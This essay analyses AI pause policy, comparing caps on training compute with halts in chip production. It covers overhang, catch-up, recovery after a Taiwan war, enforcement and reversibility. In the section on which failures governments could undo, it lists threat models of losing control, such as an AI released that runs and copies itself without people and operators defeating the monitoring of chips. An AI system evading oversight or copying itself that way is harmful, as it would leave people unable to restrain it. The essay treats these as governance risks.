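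### How the ranking could reverse

A lower cap could easily gain as much time as the halt. In the two middle rows of the table, it would have to be somewhere between 1.4 and 8 times below today's largest runs. A cap ten times below them would gain about 15 months, more than the halt in nearly every case in the table. It would probably gain even more, because it would also prohibit the largest experiments.

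The MIRI draft would cap training runs at about 1/500 the size of Grok 4's. If software progress made training ten times more efficient each year, developers would need 2.7 years just to match Grok 4 within the cap. The draft also restricts research, which should make catching up take longer.

These figures assume that the cap also covers further training of existing models. If it doesn't, they greatly overstate the delay.

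Developers could also weaken a halt by suspending their other research to make one final training run about ten times larger. In the example, a tenfold increase in training compute equals 8 to 9 months of normal progress. That would reduce the halt's 10-month gain to about 2 months, or a little more after counting the developer's lost research. A cap at today's size would prevent such a run, so it would be the stronger pause in that case.

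A company could instead move chips from serving customers to research. If it splits its compute evenly between the two, as OpenAI did in 2025, moving all of it to research would double its research compute and replace about nine months of missing growth. As in Gan's model, capabilities wouldn't be delayed at first if customers absorbed the whole shortage. But the company would lose its revenue, so few could do this for long without support from a government or very patient investors.

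Governments might also give one developer its rivals' chips, especially during a war. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* assumes that this would give the leading American company 2.5 times as much compute, which equals one year of normal growth in the stock. The number is an amateur's guess, but a government would have plenty of chips to take.

Each of these measures works only once, while the shortage from a halt grows every year. A low cap also sets developers back by a fixed amount, which better software gradually offsets. In the 30% row, the halt gains 26 to 28 months over five years, compared with about 26 for a cap at one-tenth the size of today's largest runs. The halt would gain more if older chips also wore out and nobody replaced them.

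## Which pause builds up a larger jump for later

A training cap builds up a larger jump than a production halt, because chips keep accumulating while the cap is in force. The size of the jump is uncertain, because nobody knows how fully developers would catch up after a pause, or whether chipmakers would keep expanding during one.

### What piles up under each pause

Only a cap on training runs lets the stock of AI chips keep growing. Developers would use the chips for experiments and to serve customers, but could move them to a large training run as soon as the rules allowed it.

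Software improvements pile up when developers know about them but can't yet get their full benefit. Halting chip production, or capping training runs at the size of today's largest, stores up few improvements, because developers can put most better methods into their next model right away, except those that pay off mainly in larger runs. A much lower cap would store up many more. Plan A, the proposed US-China deal, would deliberately store up improvements, because an international body would decide which published algorithms are too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that anyone who broke the deal could gain a big advantage almost instantly by using the forbidden algorithms.

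Unspent money builds up mainly under a halt, because companies that can't buy new chips may hold on to their cash. Chipmakers may also keep some factory capacity ready. Under a cap, companies keep buying chips as usual.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI*, a forum post that divides the overhang in a similar way, treats unspent money as a fixed pool. A commenter objects that the pool grows along with chip production. One developer can gather only a limited share of the world's chips, but the same share allows a bigger run when there are more chips. The pool therefore keeps growing under a training cap but not under a production halt.

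### The two-year pause on its last day

In the two-year example, capping training runs at today's largest size limits effective compute to 100 times today's level instead of 625, but the chip stock still grows 6.25-fold. If developers give training the same share of their chips as before once the cap ends, their next run can be 6.25 times larger, which would eliminate the 7-month delay from the cap.

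The table gives the size of runs relative to today's largest.

| Pause | Time gained by the last day | Largest run before the end | Largest run after the end | Jump, in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at today's largest runs | 7 months | 1 | 6.25 | 7 months |
| Cap 10 times lower | 15 months | 0.1 | 6.25 | 15 months |
| Cap 100 times lower | 24 months | 0.01 | 6.25 | 24 months |
| Production halt | 7 to 17 months | 1 | 1 | None |

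A lower cap gains more time, but more of that time could be lost in a jump after the cap ends. The jump would take a few months, because developers would still have to carry out the training run. It would be larger if training runs would otherwise have kept growing fivefold a year. The cap would then have held back a 25-fold increase, and developers would have to give training four times its usual share of their chips to make up for all of it.

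After a production halt, the size of the jump depends on how much the factories can make when they restart. If they restart at their old rate and grow as they used to, developers' chip supply stays two years behind where it would have been without the halt. If the factories instead keep expanding on schedule during the two-year halt while making no AI chips, they would make 9.4 times the existing stock in their first year back. Developers would then have about two-thirds of the chips they would have had without the halt. Real factories would probably be closer to the first case, since few companies would pay for that much capacity without being allowed to use it. Even in the second case the jump takes a year, whereas chips that accumulate during a cap on training runs can be used as soon as the cap is lifted.

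### Catching up or carrying on

The jumps in the table depend on developers being able to make good use of a sudden increase in compute. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang*, published by the AI futures research group AI Impacts, compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, AI progress has an underlying path, and developers return to it as soon as they can. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is between the two but doesn't know where. If the second model is right, the jumps don't happen, and none of the time gained by a cap is lost afterward.

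To tell the models apart, Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4 an AI system would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of compute. If it would have been nearly as good, the size of the run is what matters, and developers can catch up with a bigger one. If it would have been far worse, developers also needed the methods, data and experience they built up in the following years.

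Similarly, Stein-Perlman asked in 2023 whether a developer could quickly do a training run of 10^28 FLOP without wasting most of the compute. Such a run was far out of reach then. It would be about twenty times the size of Grok 4's, and three data centers as big as the largest known one could now do it in about three months. If a developer tries it and the model is as good as the trend in smaller runs predicts, that would be decent evidence that developers could catch up after a pause.

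The 2018 question matters less for a training cap than it first seems. Under a cap, researchers would keep improving their methods and data, and would miss only the experience of doing large runs. Stein-Perlman expects a run of 10^28 FLOP to go better if the developer did one of 10^27 the year before, though he can't say how much better. After a cap at today's size, the next run would be about six times larger than the last, an increase developers have managed before, but after a cap 100 times lower, it would be 625 times larger. The first attempts at that scale might well go badly, so the 24-month jump in the table is less believable than the 7-month one.

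AI Impacts also describes several feedback loops that make full catch-up less likely. Better AI brings in revenue, investment, talented staff and user data, and speeds up research. A developer that stops progressing loses some of each. But if training runs were capped at today's size, most of these loops would continue, because developers could still sell their models and improve them with better software.

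Lifland's estimate of a very small effect from Anthropic's pretraining delay fits the catch-up model. However, the estimate comes from a simulation, and nobody could detect such a small difference in the finished AI model.

Making compute more expensive doesn't create this kind of overhang. A developer under a cap has chips that it would use for a bigger run if it were allowed to, but one facing high prices is already doing the biggest run it considers worth the money. A production halt works mostly by raising prices, because it makes chips scarce, and they stay scarce for a while after the halt ends. The effect of a tax on using compute is less clear, because factories might keep making chips that the tax keeps out of large runs. If a legislature suddenly repealed the tax, developers could use those chips immediately.

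An overhang does harm only if the restriction ends suddenly or somebody evades it. Stein-Perlman therefore suggests a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety tests for large runs, instead of a ceiling that expires.

### Less time at the levels that matter

Calero thinks a short pause can leave safety researchers worse off. He thinks preparation is most useful during the "critical window", his term for the range of capabilities just before AI becomes dangerous. If progress resumes at its old pace after a six-month pause, the window comes six months later but lasts no longer. If progress catches up to where it would have been without the pause, developers may rush through the window.

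In the two-year example, suppose the window runs from 100 to 2,500 times today's effective compute. At the normal rate of 25-fold a year, developers would spend 12 months in it. Under a two-year cap at today's size, they would reach 100 on the day the cap ends, jump immediately to 625, and leave the window about 5 months later. The cap would delay the start of the window by 7 months without delaying its end, so researchers would lose more than half of it. After a production halt, they would get the full 12 months, starting at least 7 months later than without a pause.

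That is the worst case for a cap, because the jump happens inside the window. If the window started at 625, the cap would not change its length. If it ran from 4 to 100, the cap would lengthen it from 12 months to about 17, because only software would move developers through it. Calero makes the same point more generally. Longer and stricter pauses build up a larger overhang, but if the window is still far away when the pause ends, the overhang has time to shrink before developers reach it.

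Calero concludes that a slowdown should continue through the window, such as under a training cap that rises slowly. In the example, either pause would stretch the window to 17 months or more if it stayed in force throughout. His advice is good if people can recognize the window while they are in it, which he doubts. He also sees a danger in keeping the slowdown in place too long, because as the overhang grows, reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper, so more developers can do it and each has more to gain.

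The 2023 forum post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes that any of this makes a pause harmful. If dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause, the pause has clearly delayed it. The post treats the snapback as a side effect, and argues that people should assume a side effect is smaller than the main effect unless they have good evidence otherwise. For a pause to do net harm, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most, and lessons from research on more capable models would have to still apply to dangerous ones.

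These are reasonable replies to people who oppose every pause, but they are weaker arguments for choosing a cap over a halt. Few chips accumulate during a halt, so defending one doesn't require these replies.

Even some supporters of slowing down share Calero's worry. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* says that an ineffective pause could leave the world with more compute, less political will and a faster, more dangerous takeoff later. It still says that a simple slowdown is probably better than none, but that going from a simple slowdown to a well-managed one would make a bigger difference than going from none to a simple one.

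### Whether chipmakers would keep investing

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* mainly argues that a pause would also slow everything that adds to the overhang. If developers can't do larger training runs, they have less use for new chips. Chipmakers then spend less on better designs and new factories, investors put less money into research, and fewer people enter the field. Much of this work also has to happen in sequence, so developers couldn't catch up on all of it at once when the pause ended.

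A commenter replies that during a three-year pause, Nvidia might release three generations of graphics cards, each four times better than the last, so the same money would buy 64 times as much compute. If algorithms also improved 64-fold, effective compute would be 4,096 times greater. If the amount developers were willing to spend also doubled each year, the next training run would use about 32,000 times as much effective compute.

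This figure is much too high. Nvidia has released a new generation of these cards about every two years, so three years would bring an eightfold improvement at the commenter's own rate. Developers could also use most of the better algorithms during the pause, so those wouldn't add much to the jump at the end. That leaves the eightfold improvement in hardware and the eightfold increase in spending, or 64-fold in total. For comparison, over three years the chip stock would grow about 16-fold at 2.5-fold a year, and training runs would grow 125-fold at fivefold a year.

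Other commenters point out that chips have many uses besides training frontier models, and this objection has become much stronger since 2023. Final training runs use only a few percent of the world's AI chips, and a cap at today's size would only keep that demand from growing. Demand for inference exceeds what companies can supply, so a factory that loses one buyer can sell to another.

The post had drawn the opposite conclusion from the 2023 chip shortage. If chipmakers expanded cautiously during a boom, they might be even more cautious after losing their largest customers. That could still happen, but a training cap in 2026 wouldn't take those customers away.

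Companies are also slow to adjust big projects. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Companies would therefore have planned many of the new data centers before a two-year cap began, and would probably finish most of them.

A long or very low cap is harder to judge. Companies are spending so much on data centers partly because they expect much better models, and they might cancel projects if a treaty ruled out such models for a decade. Calero thinks a five-year limit on research compute could slow hardware progress, because chipmakers improve by making and selling large numbers of chips. He adds that the slowdown might not happen while compute is so scarce, and he isn't confident either way.

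If chipmakers did cut back, a cap would become a little more like a halt. If the stock of chips only doubled each year during the two-year cap, the jump at the end would fall from 7 months of progress to 5, and nearly 2 months of delay would become permanent. If the stock grew only 1.5-fold a year, the jump would be 3 months and the permanent delay almost 4.

One commenter would rather pause the most advanced hardware than training runs, because if a large chip factory opens five years late, its owner can't make up the lost time the way programmers can.

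### The search for overhangs in other technologies

If pauses usually led to jumps, history should contain examples. Jeffrey Heninger looked for them in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, and his short answer is no.

He examined several hundred graphs of technological progress. They came from a database with 135 entries, most of them on costs and production, and from 21 earlier AI Impacts case studies of sudden progress. He looked for steady growth, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. When he found this pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had caused the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

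The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other purposes. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Few people spent much money on record-breaking cars, so a more important technology might have adopted jet engines sooner and more smoothly.

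Other cases fit less well:

- **Fiber-optic cables** have almost exactly the right shape, but the delay was internal. Engineers had to make three changes at once before the next generation would work.
- **Particle accelerators** alternated between slow and fast progress as physicists exhausted one design and invented another.
- **Alcohol** was illegal in the United States from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more efficient. Heninger found no good data on production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in prices.
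- **Nuclear power** was getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules made it more expensive. Its supporters say that lighter regulation could cut construction costs tenfold. If the overhang theory applied in full, they should expect costs to fall about a millionfold, to where the old trend would be by now.

Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After biologists paused research on recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, they replaced the ban with strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, and the people are slow to come back. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for its inputs, those inputs improve more slowly too. He still considers an overhang plausible for AI, but thinks progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate.

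One objection to applying Heninger's graphs to AI is that AI's main input keeps getting cheaper and more plentiful. The concrete, steel and labor in a nuclear plant didn't get much cheaper while construction stalled, so there was little to catch up with. A fair test needs a technology that outsiders stopped while its most important input kept improving quickly. Hardly any of Heninger's hundreds of graphs meet that condition, but the land speed record does, and it is also the one that shows a jump.

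Heninger explains why the land speed record is a special case. Fast cars make up almost none of the market for jet engines, so engines kept improving without them. He expected AI to be different because AI companies buy so many of the world's advanced chips. But he was imagining a ban on all progress in AI capabilities. A cap on training runs affects only a small part of the demand for chips, so it is much more like the land speed record. His findings are more reassuring about a production halt, which also stops the supply of new AI chips.

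Warships may be another example. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited battleships while aircraft kept improving, and the United States later built aircraft carriers very quickly. But by then it was at war and would have built many ships anyway.

### Efficiency learned under scarcity

A production halt could also build up a later jump by pushing developers to get more from the chips they have. Developers with plenty of new chips can improve their models by training larger ones, so they may neglect efficiency. If new chips stopped arriving, they would have to look harder for efficient methods. Some of these methods might work even better in larger training runs, and developers would get that added benefit once chip production resumed.

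Stein-Perlman is skeptical of this kind of argument. He asks why a developer that could make much faster progress on algorithms just by trying wasn't already doing so. Leading developers don't lack money for such research, and he doubts that staff who work on larger runs could easily switch to it. A possible answer is that scarcity changes what researchers look for. Those who expect twice as many chips next year want methods that use the extra chips, and might never try the methods that researchers with a fixed number of chips would try first.

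Chinese developers are the best available test of how a chip shortage affects efficiency, because they have worked with far fewer chips for years. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined. Scarcity may have made these developers more efficient, as Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.4 suggest. But a shortage also makes it harder to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and Chinese models still trail the American ones. Some of their apparent efficiency also comes from distillation, which wouldn't be an option for the leading developers in a halt.

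In the two-year example, scarcity would have to make software another 2.6 times better just to make up for the missing chips if 30% of the growth in research effort normally comes from new chips, and almost 8 times better if 70% does. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, where software progress depends only on the compute used for experiments, scarcity can't help at all.

Developers would also put most of what they did find straight into their next models, which would speed up progress during the halt and leave less for afterwards. Only methods that work much better at larger scale would have to wait for new chips. These may be important, since the transformer's advantage over the older design grew with the size of the run. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* also focuses on whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones, and says that a software-only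 intelligence explosion is less likely if the most important improvements take a lot of compute to demonstrate. During a halt, though, developers could still test new methods in runs as large as today's, so they would probably discover most of the useful ones before the new chips arrived.

A training cap creates scarcity too. Developers would want to get as much as possible out of each permitted run, and a growing supply of chips for experiments would help them do it. When the cap ended, they could immediately use what they had learned in much larger runs. So if scarcity does lead to valuable discoveries, a cap might well build up more of them than a halt to chip production.

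A halt has another advantage once AI can do research by itself. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI* assumes that AI starts doing so at a fixed level of capability, which developers can reach through more spending, better hardware or better software. If they get there mostly by spending more, the AI researchers still have many easy software improvements to find and a bigger cluster to run on. In the post's simulation, using up the room for more spending three times as fast beforehand made the later explosion about twice as fast. The author chose several of the numbers almost arbitrarily, so only the direction of the effect means much.

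Halting chip production should build up a smaller jump than capping training runs. When developers reach 625 times today's effective compute, they would have 6.25 times today's chips after a two-year cap, but only two or three times after a two-year halt. After the halt, they would have relied more on software progress to reach that level, so they would have less of it left to make and fewer chips on which to run AI researchers. Better software would let each chip run more of those researchers, which would partly offset having fewer chips.

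Forethought adds that the number of projects matters as well as their speed. Under Plan A, during the 2030s, more and more companies and countries would acquire enough chips and software to start a dangerously fast intelligence explosion, and a single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week. Software would also keep improving under a production halt, but the spread would be slower because newcomers could get chips only from existing owners.

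## Which pause is easier to end and which is easier to keep

Whether a pause is "reversible" involves two separate questions: how fast AI progress could resume once people wanted it to, and how well the pause would hold until then. A training cap is much quicker to end than a production halt, but a halt is probably easier to keep because inspectors can watch a few factories more easily than thousands of computations.

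### Ending a cap

A government can repeal a cap on training runs in a day, and the chips are already in data centers with power and cooling. Developers would still have to plan a larger run and take chips away from customers and experiments, and the run might take three months. The first models trained above the old limit would probably arrive within about six months.

Governments can also lift a cap partially. They could raise the limit tenfold or let a single project exceed it, then restore the old limit if the results were alarming. A halt is less flexible because the chips a restarted factory makes will still exist if the factory stops again.

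Physical restrictions would make a cap slower to end. For example, if Krueger's inference-only chips had replaced most of today's chips, repealing the cap would achieve little until factories made new chips that could train models.

### Restarting an intact factory

A wafer spends roughly 100 days in an advanced fab. The chips then need packaging and installation, and Epoch AI assumes half a quarter to two quarters between a sale and a working chip. So even a fab in full working order would need about five to ten months before its first new AI chips were running.

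The factories' condition at the end of a halt would depend on what they did during it. The processor fabs could keep making phone processors and retain their staff. The packaging and memory plants would have a harder time, since AI companies buy most of their advanced output. Some of these plants might lay off engineers or let equipment decay.

In a study of Taiwan's options during an invasion, written for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, Yadav and Reason write that ASML's lithography machines need constant maintenance and might not work properly for even a day without somebody in charge of them. A plant left empty for five years would presumably take much longer to restart than one stopped for six months. Nobody has tried such a restart with a whole industry, so any exact figure for how long it would take would be a guess.

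Developers would also need somewhere to put the chips. Epoch AI estimates how long it takes to get compute at different scales:

| What a developer has to do | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| Rent chips that a cloud company already has | Almost none |
| Buy tens of thousands of chips | About half a year |
| Build a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or a power plant for it | 2 to 3 years |

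After a cap, most developers would be in the first row or already own the chips. After a halt, they would be in the second row if companies had kept building data centers, and in the third or fourth if they hadn't. Companies could build data centers while the factories restart, and some build much faster than average. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

### Replacing destroyed factories

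A war over Taiwan could destroy the factories, and estimates of the recovery time range from under two years to several decades. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* credits an earlier report with the estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a prediction from a 2022 discussion that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

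These estimates measure different things. The 20-month estimate for catching up with TSMC sounds like it refers to how soon Samsung or Intel could make chips as good as TSMC's. The post doesn't explain how the report arrived at that number, but it is plausible under this interpretation because both companies already have advanced fabs. Twenty months is much too short to replace everything Taiwan makes. *United States, Taiwan, and Semiconductors*, a 2023 report from the Project 2049 Institute and US-Taiwan Business Council, says that replacing it would be "nearly impossible" even over several years.

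The 15-year figure assumes that nearly everything else is gone too. Taiwan's suppliers make specialized materials that fabs in other countries depend on, and much of TSMC's advantage comes from its engineers' knowledge. Without those engineers, new fabs might produce mostly defective chips for years. One commenter on the post thinks the figure is out of date because TSMC's Arizona fab is now operating and governments have started to address other weak points in the supply chain.

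Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) gives the longest estimate, saying that building alternative sources of chips will take decades. But it is discussing how Europe could prepare, and it describes Europe as short of both money and political will.

The one real case of TSMC's production spreading abroad is the company's own expansion. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success* reports that its ventures in the United States, Japan and Germany are all producing wafers after five years. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had predicted that the American venture would be "a very expensive exercise in futility". Five years is close to Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years for a new leading-edge fab. But TSMC could send experienced engineers from Taiwan, and it was adding factories one at a time in peacetime.

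Sabotage is a middle case. Yadav and Reason think Taiwan would be more likely to disable its fabs than to demolish them, for instance by contaminating the optics of the lithography machines or spoiling the photomasks, the patterned plates that fabs use to print circuits. An ordinary order of replacement lithography machines takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, according to Epoch AI, and installing them and reducing defects brings the total to about two years. Replacing all of TSMC's machines at once would take far longer, because TSMC owns about half of ASML's machines worldwide.

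Combining these estimates gives a rough picture:

| State of the factories | Slowest step | Time until new AI chips are running |
|---|---|---|
| Intact and making other chips | Producing and installing the first batch | 5 to 10 months |
| Standing, with sabotaged machines | Getting new machines | 2 years or more |
| Destroyed, but the engineers are available | Building new fabs | 4 to 5 years for the first ones |
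| Destroyed, with engineers and suppliers lost | Relearning how to make the chips | Perhaps a decade or more |

Even in the third case, the engineers have to be willing to take the job. Yadav and Reason discuss evacuating the most important of TSMC's roughly 73,000 employees, and note that some of those evacuated might have settled elsewhere by the time a war ended.

AI companies would probably recover before everyone else, because they could outbid other buyers for the remaining supply. If Bloomberg Economics is right that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's cutting-edge processors, the remaining 38% is about three times the 12% that AI chips used in 2025. Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to another company's manufacturing process, order new photomasks and fix early defects, which could easily take a year or two. The 20-month estimate might therefore be about right for a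 partial recovery in AI processors, as long as the war didn't disrupt South Korea's factories and someone found a way to package the chips.

The chip supply would have little slack. Stratechery's *TSMC risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said the AI buildout is short of chips, not power.

A blockade might end much sooner than a war. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that intact factories could become leverage in negotiations, and that the United States might loosen its export controls or give China access to TSMC's technology in a settlement. The supply shock could then end within months, and Chinese developers might end up with more chips than before.

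### Why a fixed cap weakens

A fixed cap weakens as better software gets more out of every FLOP. Suppose a dangerous ability would take 10^27 FLOP to train today, and governments cap training runs at half that, 5×10^26 FLOP, which is about the size of Grok 4's training run. If the compute needed for the ability falls threefold a year, the low end of the estimates, developers could legally train a model with that ability in less than eight months.

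To keep the original safety margin, governments would have to lower the cap just as fast:

| Years from now | FLOP needed for the ability | Cap that keeps the twofold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 5×10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3×10^26 | 1.7×10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1×10^26 | 5.6×10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7×10^25 | 1.9×10^25 |
| 5 | 4.1×10^24 | 2.1×10^24 |

By the fifth year, the cap would prohibit a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

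A lower starting point buys time. If the cap begins *m* times below what the ability needs, and software improves by a factor of *s* a year, it lasts

log *m* / log *s*

years without any changes. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP is 1,000 times below the 10^27 in this example, so it would last 6.3 years at *s* = 3. At *s* = 10, it would last three years, and at *s* = 60, only 20 months. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to keep *s* low.

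Lowering the cap stops working once people can train the dangerous model on chips that nobody monitors. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and 16 H100s can perform about 5×10^23 FLOP in a year. In the example with *s* = 3, that becomes enough to train the dangerous model after about seven years. From then on, the size limit for unmonitored clusters would have to fall as well, from 16 chips to about five a year later and to fewer than two the year after. Barnett thinks that limiting compute would probably become infeasible at some point if software kept improving, for example if a single consumer graphics card were enough.

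Lowering the cap is also hard politically. Each reduction bans training runs that were legal the year before, and nobody can say exactly when a reduction is necessary. If governments can't agree on a new limit, the old one stays in place and becomes less effective over time.

A production halt also weakens as software improves, since every existing chip does the work of three when software becomes three times as efficient. But a halt has no numerical limit to update, so it doesn't depend on governments agreeing every year. The disadvantage is that they can tighten it only by removing chips that people already own.

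### Watching factories and watching data centers

Better software and more chips both make a cap harder to enforce. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote for AI Impacts that it is much easier to monitor every run above 10^26 FLOP than every run above 10^20, and that any given threshold gets harder to monitor as the world's compute grows, though monitoring might also improve. If a government keeps lowering its cap while factories keep making chips, it has to find smaller runs among a growing number of chips.

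For example, suppose inspectors never find 1% of the world's AI chips. For the chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, that share was equivalent to about 130,000 H100s. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year under a cap and inspectors keep missing 1%, the hidden chips are equivalent to about 2 million H100s after three years. Under a production halt, the figure stays at about 130,000. The software on them would be at least 27 times better in both cases, so a halt limits the number of hidden chips but doesn't make them safe.

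Violations of a halt also take longer to have an effect. A country that secretly built a fab would need years to produce a useful number of chips, and even one that restarted an existing fab would need months. But a large cluster already in operation could complete a training run above the MIRI draft's limit within hours, so inspectors of a cap have to catch a violation almost as it happens or prevent it with hardware.

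Barnett agrees that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. He doesn't expect that to change soon, since new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. For existing chips, he worries about smuggling and governments that stockpile chips because they expect a prohibition. Some chips are in military data centers that no government would want foreigners to inspect. Stockpiling could also undermine a production halt, since buyers would rush to order chips once they heard a halt was coming.

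If states stopped trusting the monitoring under a cap, the last resort would be to disconnect the chips. Barnett suggests that a rival's inspectors could confirm that the power was off. A production halt that aims only to stop new chips needs nothing so intrusive.

### Which failures governments could undo

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

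| Rating | Ways to lose control |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Operators defeat the monitoring of chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international inspections; nobody punishes violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips become too hard to find; new chips become too hard to track; developers learn to train across scattered clusters; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries |
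| Almost impossible to reverse | Software keeps improving; new methods or heavier use of inference make training limits obsolete; somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; somebody releases an AI that can run and copy itself without people |

The ratings are one researcher's judgments, and they don't compare the two pauses directly. They are still useful for seeing what each pause protects.

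A halt mainly protects against the first two failures in the middle row, because chips would stop spreading to new owners and there would be no new chips to track. Barnett's text is more pessimistic than the table on this point. It says that widespread proliferation of chips might be "effectively irreversible", which strengthens the case for halting production early. A cap addresses the bottom row, since it is meant to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. Neither pause stops software from improving, although a halt should slow the improvement.

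The table also suggests that a short lapse is worse under a cap. Most of the reversible failures are political. For example, a government that stops inspecting data centers can start again after the next election. But if a developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model in the meantime, the failure belongs in the bottom row, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. If a production halt lapses for six months, the world has more chips than it should, which is bad but may be reversible.

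A halt on chip production, however, does not prohibit dangerous training runs. If existing chips are enough to train a dangerous model, even a perfectly enforced halt could end up in the bottom row without lapsing.

One of the failures Barnett describes is a side effect of making a cap tolerable. The longer people keep using AI during the pause, the more the economy may depend on it, and the harder it becomes to tighten the rules later. This dependence can grow quickly under a cap, since new chips keep arriving to serve customers. A halt would slow it but cause more complaints from the start.

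### How each pause could collapse

Stein-Perlman lists several ways that a ceiling on training compute could suddenly disappear. It could expire or end automatically when some condition is met. A court could find it illegal. A government could repeal it because attitudes to AI had changed, or because of a "Sputnik moment", when a rival's success frightens a country into racing, as the Soviet satellite did in 1957. Companies could also evade the ceiling while it was still formally in force.

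A cap in one country is especially hard to keep. Stein-Perlman thinks very strict American rules could make leading labs try to leave, or could quickly make American labs, and therefore the rules, irrelevant. Foreign developers would catch up, which makes a Sputnik moment more likely. Pressure for repeal also grows each year the cap lasts, because chips pile up and developers have more to gain from lifting it.

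Like a cap, a deliberate production halt could end by repeal, expiry or court ruling, and it would have powerful opponents from the start. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers could keep selling under a cap, but a halt would take away some of their most profitable business. South Korea and Taiwan would lose exports. So a halt is probably harder to adopt and might face more pressure for repeal. However, the delay after repeal protects a halt, because a government that repeals it in a panic has at least five months or so to change its mind before many new chips are running.

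Governments can't repeal a supply shock, but they can pay to rebuild, and the risk of a shock has already led them to start spending. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) lists the American CHIPS Act of 2022, with $39 billion in grants and a 25% tax credit, alongside similar programs in Europe, China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and India. BCG, the consulting firm that worked on the report, projects $2.3 trillion of investment in chip fabrication from 2024 to 2032, compared with $720 billion in the previous ten years, or about three and a half times as much per year. After an actual war, governments would probably spend much more.

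AI is part of the reason for this spending. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) urges countries to make AI chips at home because an invasion of Taiwan could give China a decisive advantage in AI. Governments that rebuilt for this reason would want the new factories to supply AI developers first.

Rebuilding would also make a later pause harder to arrange. If a shock led the United States, Europe, Japan, India and China to build separate supply chains, inspectors would have many more factories to watch, some in places whose governments didn't want them there. Barnett points out that a war would also destroy the diplomatic contacts needed for an agreement. A pause caused by a supply shock might therefore last several years and then leave the world with less control over chips than before.

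### The rejected slowdown of September 2026

Competition with a rival country can defeat a proposed slowdown, as it already has in the United States. In *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, Hsiao (2026) reports for the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES that President Donald Trump rejected the AI industry's proposal to slow the development of frontier models, on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China. The same weekend, Chinese president Xi Jinping promoted a China-led network for open-source AI in developing countries at a summit in New Delhi. The executive who had proposed the slowdown conceded that a limit both countries could verify might not be achievable.

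No cap existed yet when this objection was raised. It was enough that China hadn't agreed to slow down, even without a breakthrough by a rival. The same objection would threaten an existing cap, because a president who thinks this way could repeal a cap just as easily as refuse one.

Trump's argument would also apply to an American halt on chip production, perhaps more strongly, since China could keep making its own chips. It is weaker against a joint halt or cap that both sides could verify.

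The president's refusal also didn't determine what companies would do. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay about two and a half months later. It can start or end such a delay without anyone's permission.

### Who wants an easy exit

Adjustable limits like Calero's make sense to people who think nobody can know in advance how dangerous a given level of AI will be. If a cap turns out to be too strict, people lose medical advances and economic growth for nothing, but the cap can be loosened quickly. A government may also be more willing to try a pause it can end. To people who think this way, a halt that takes months or years to undo is a poor option, and a war that takes a decade to recover from is much worse.

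People who think the next big training run could be catastrophic worry instead that a pause will end too early. Stein-Perlman notes that some policies only help if they last a long time, and that repealing them too early might be very bad. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that a government abandons a pause for poor reasons, the pause has a 51% chance of surviving three years and a 33% chance of surviving five. At those odds, it matters a lot whether a repeal takes effect in a day or in a year.

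Countries also want an easier exit for themselves than for their rivals. The United States, for example, would like to be able to leave an agreement quickly if China cheated, without China being able to do the same. Any treaty would have to give both countries roughly the same terms, which is why Scher and colleagues care about breakout time. A slow exit is reassuring when it binds both sides, but a production halt provides that reassurance only if it comes with some control over existing chips.
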